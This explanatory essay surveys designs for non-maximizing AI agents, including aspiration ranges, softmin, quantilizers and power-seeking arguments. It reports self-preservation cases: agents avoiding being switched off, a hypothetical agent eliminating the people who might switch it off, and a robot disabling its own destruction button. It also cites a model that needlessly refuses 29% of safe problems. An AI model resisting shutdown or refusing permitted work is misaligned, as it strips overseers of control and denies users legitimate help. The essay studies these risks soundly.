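Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the design to several quantities at once. Heitzig is one of the colleagues. In their shopping example, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most 1 euro each:

cost ≤ oranges + apples = 10.

Money is one more quantity to keep within a range, and its upper limit works as a resource cap. An agent that can buy its ten pieces of fruit for 9 euros has no reason to look for bruised fruit at 6 euros, or to avoid a shop that charges 10.

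These limits also apply to averages, so the agent could buy twenty pieces for 20 euros on half its trips and nothing on the others, which is no use to a household that eats ten pieces a week. Dima and colleagues allow a designer to prevent this by setting limits on the probability of an event. For example, the designer could require at least a 95% chance of bringing home exactly ten pieces and at most a 1% chance of spending more than 10 euros.

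### Three ways to gather fourteen apples

An agent given a range still has to choose among the plans that stay within it. Heitzig and his colleagues tried some simple measures of how extreme an action is on the task of bringing home 14 apples in a week. For each measure, the table shows what an agent does if it minimizes that measure every day.

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested, day by day |
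|---|---|
| Distance between its target and the middle of what it can still reach | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Size of the day's harvest or meal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Both measures added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple |

The measure in the top row was meant to keep the agent away from the limits of what it can do. If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, the other six days could bring its total to anything from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36. The middle of that range is *a*, and the agent gets it as close as possible to the target of 14 by harvesting six. It then needs eight more, so it harvests six on the second day and two on the third. After that it needs zero more, which is the middle of the range it can still reach, so it rests.

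An agent that minimizes the size of each day's change does nothing as long as it can still harvest 14 apples in the days that follow. After four idle days, three days remain. The sixth and seventh days can yield at most 12 apples in total, so the agent has to harvest two on the fifth day and six on each of those days.

Both measures were supposed to prevent extreme actions, yet each makes the agent work at its limit for two days. Harvesting two apples a day would avoid this, but none of the three rules leads to it. Heitzig and his colleagues attribute the problem to measuring only one step ahead. This seems right, because an agent that minimized the sum of the squared daily changes over the whole week would harvest two a day. That plan scores 28, compared with 76 for the plans the two measures produce. So strict minimization works here with the right measure, but it is much easier to tell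 whether a measure is right for picking apples than for managing the climate.

### Why they choose at random

Heitzig and his colleagues expected to find many plausible measures of safety and to be tempted to combine them into one score for the agent to minimize. They call this a trap. Any list of measures will probably leave something out, and an agent that minimizes an incomplete score has a misspecified objective, which they set out to avoid.

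They recommend softmin instead, a random choice rule that favours options with a low score without always taking the lowest. If L is an option's score, or loss, the agent chooses that option with a probability proportional to

e^(−βL).

When β is zero, every option is equally likely. When β is very large, the agent almost always takes the option with the lowest loss. If a designer doesn't know what β should be, the project suggests fixing the odds between the best and worst options, which gives

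β = ln(odds)/(highest loss − lowest loss).

Suppose three options have losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the designer sets the odds at 4 to 1. Then β is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the options get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Choosing with these probabilities also makes the agent less likely to pick an option because of an error in that option's score. In the earlier example of a thousand plans that all truly used 10 units, odds of 4 to 1 would reduce the average underestimate from 3.2 units to about 0.2.

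The drawback is that the agent sometimes knowingly takes a bad option. If it faces the same three options every day for a week, it has a 66% chance of taking the worst one at least once. Because the odds are fixed, they also don't depend on how bad the worst option is. With losses of 0, 1 and 1,000, the agent would still take the last option 11% of the time.

The project could handle a disastrous option by having the agent discard every option whose loss is more than a tenth of the way from the lowest loss to the highest, then use softmin on the rest. This removes the option with a loss of 1,000 and leaves the other two about equally likely. But with losses of 0, 0.5 and 1, the same filter leaves only the best option, so the agent strictly minimizes again. A fixed limit on loss would avoid both problems if the designer knew where to set it.

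### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. It then picks at random from the best actions, say the top 1%, in proportion to those probabilities.

The base distribution loosely limits a quantilizer's average resource use, even though the quantilizer doesn't consider resource use when choosing an action. Picking from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so average resource use can rise by at most a factor of 100. If ordinary ways of painting a car use 5 units of energy on average, the quantilizer uses at most 500 on average. Picking from the top 10% lowers the limit to 50 units, but the results will usually be worse. A plan to turn half the solar system into paint factories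 is so rare in ordinary behaviour that it would still be very unlikely if it became 100 times as likely.

According to *Mild optimization*, a quantilizer is also less willing than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer, which is a step towards reflective stability. The main drawback described in the entry is that a quantilizer would probably fall short of good outcomes that are very unlikely under ordinary behaviour.

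Heitzig also objects to picking whole plans at random because there may be too many to consider and dangerous ones may not be rare. The apple example illustrates both problems. The agent has almost 63 million possible sequences of daily changes, and of the 965,644 that end with 14 apples, only 1,709 never change the stock by more than three in a day. An agent that chose among the successful plans with equal probability would have such a moderate week about 0.18% of the time. Softmin over whole plans, with odds of 4 to 1, could raise this to at most 0.7%. A quantilizer that imitated experienced apple pickers would do much better, because its base distribution would already favour moderate weeks.

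### A utility that falls after enough

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggest keeping the maximizer and changing what it maximizes. Their utility is non-monotonic, meaning that it rises up to a satisfactory amount ω and then falls:

utility = −|ω − total reward|.

One example is an agent that gathers resources alongside others and shouldn't take more than it needs. If it needs ten units, its utility is zero when it has exactly ten and −3 when it has seven or thirteen.

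Setting a target ω works badly as a way to control spending. If ω is 10 euros and the agent finds its fruit for 7, it would score higher by paying 3 euros more for nothing. A range from 0 to 10 euros gives it no reason to do that. Even when the formula measures something the agent ought to collect, the agent is still a maximizer with one best total. If the target is ten units and the agent can never be quite certain that it has ten, it has the same reason to keep counting as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

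The formula does have an advantage over a range for the average, because it can be applied to each outcome separately. Suppose an agent that needs ten units has an equal chance of gathering 0 or 20. The average is ten, so scoring the average gives 0, the best possible score. Scoring each outcome and then averaging gives −10, the same as gathering nothing. Vamplew and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome first when the result of each run matters, as it would with the ice age and the greenhouse effect. The agent then has to remember how much it has gathered, because the value of the next unit depends on that amount. They also suggest training the agent for many values of ω at once, so that its user can compare the results and choose how much is enough.

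### Would such agents seek power?

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that satisficers tend to seek power for most of the goals someone might give them. His example is a robot that can pick a cherry, an apple or a banana. The three fruits are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the robot in some order, so there are six possible sets of preferences. The robot picks at random from the fruits that reach its threshold.

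With a threshold of 3, only one fruit passes, which is the cherry in two of the six cases and the apple or banana in the other four. With a threshold of 2, two fruits pass. In two cases the robot never picks the cherry, and in the other four it has an even chance of picking it. With a threshold of 1, it picks the cherry one time in three. No threshold makes the robot favour the cherry in more cases than it favours the other two fruits, because there are two of them.

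The cherry can stand for being switched off, which leads to one outcome, and the other fruits for the outcomes an agent could bring about by staying on and gaining resources. There may be an enormous number of these outcomes, so for most possible preferences the agent is more likely to stay on. Turner extends the argument to every rule that depends only on expected utility, including accepting a plan only if its expected utility is exactly 1 and grading plans by how close their expected utility comes to a threshold. The argument can therefore still apply to an agent given a range to stay within, or one whose utility falls once it has more than enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, traces the tendency to how easily a change of goal can redirect an agent's choices.

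Heitzig replied that Turner is counting plans and seems to assume that the agent chooses among the acceptable ones with equal probability. Heitzig's own agents would choose using safety criteria, including measures of how much power each plan gives the agent. Turner's argument doesn't apply to these agents, because an agent that penalizes power can prefer one plan to another with the same expected utility.

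The number of plans of each kind still matters if the agent chooses by softmin. Suppose one acceptable plan gives the agent little power and has a loss of 0, while a hundred others give it a lot of power and have a loss of 1. If softmin favors the modest plan over each of the others by 4 to 1, the agent picks it only 4% of the time. To pick it 99% of the time, the odds would have to be 9,900 to 1, which is close to strict minimization. A limit that excluded the hundred powerful plans would be more reliable.

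Rerunning an agent can also undo the safety gained by choosing plans at random, a point made about quantilizers in a comment on Turner's argument. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans do anything useful, a tenth of those are dangerous, and all the other plans are harmless. A single run has a one in a thousand chance of producing a dangerous plan. If a user keeps running the agent until it does something useful, the chance rises to one in ten.

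In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that theorems of this kind show that an agent would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Even if power would help an agent reach most goals, the agent might not pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several limits is similar in that it can't breach one limit to get more of something else, but its designer has to think of each limit in advance.

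A limited goal can also conflict with what people want. One of Heitzig's readers imagined an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips and decides that the surest way to get them is to eliminate the people who might switch it off. Heitzig agreed that ranges don't solve this. He said they may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan, and he thought an AI should reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals.

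### The optimization that remains

To know which totals it can still reach, the agent has to work out how it would get the highest and lowest ones. An agent managing the climate, for example, would have to calculate how to make the Earth as hot as possible and how to make it as cold as possible before aiming for something in between. Heitzig's project allows some optimization of this kind inside the agent's calculations, but forbids the agent to act so as to maximize a function of the state of the world. Somebody who gained control of the agent could still misuse its plans for reaching the extremes.

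The calculation is manageable in small cases. The apple-picking agent can find its limits by working backwards from the last day, which means checking 3,367 combinations of day, stock and action instead of 63 million sequences. An agent with several quantities needs one more reference plan than there are quantities, so it needs four for oranges, apples and money. Each plan pushes the totals as far as it can in some direction. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable plans, but if the plans they tried pointed in random directions, the search would need seven on average for three quantities. This computing doesn't count towards the 10 euros unless the designer adds it.

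Some of the safety measures require optimization too. Dima and colleagues propose one called disordering potential, which is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from its current position. An agent that keeps this low avoids situations in which a fault could do great damage. But calculating it requires the agent to find the most disorderly way it could behave.

The project also assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and that training can't change it. This would prevent the drift out of range that Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw in language models. It also means a language model alone can't be this kind of agent, although it could supply the predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

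### Later designs

Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent something to increase again. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot that tries to raise people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They keep the random choice to avoid the risks of over-optimization. In the version they published a year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two outcomes. The robot picks an action that leads to Q bits of long-term power with a probability proportional to

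2^(βQ).

If β is 2, an action that is one bit better is four times as likely. A low β makes the robot more likely to take actions it can see are harmful, while a high β makes it more likely to take actions that appear helpful only because the model is wrong or the measure leaves something out.

They also considered a limit, such as requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. They noted that this might leave the robot with no permissible action, a problem that soft maximization avoids. But soft maximization doesn't correct the measure of human power. In their analysis, the robot usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive the person of its help.

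When no option satisfies its limits, an agent can also refuse to act. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built a small model with adjustable targets and fixed minimum standards for qualities such as security. They tested it on 80 problems where all the proposed actions were unacceptable, such as wiping a live database or cracking password files. It refused all 80, but it also refused 29% of the time in a set of problems that did have a safe answer.

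Another model, which could refuse but had no targets or minimum standards, also refused all 80 and needlessly refused only 12.5% of the problems with a safe answer. The minimum standards helped when Hegelich and colleagues changed them between two versions of a problem. The model with standards answered both versions correctly in 24 of 48 pairs, while the model without them did so in none.
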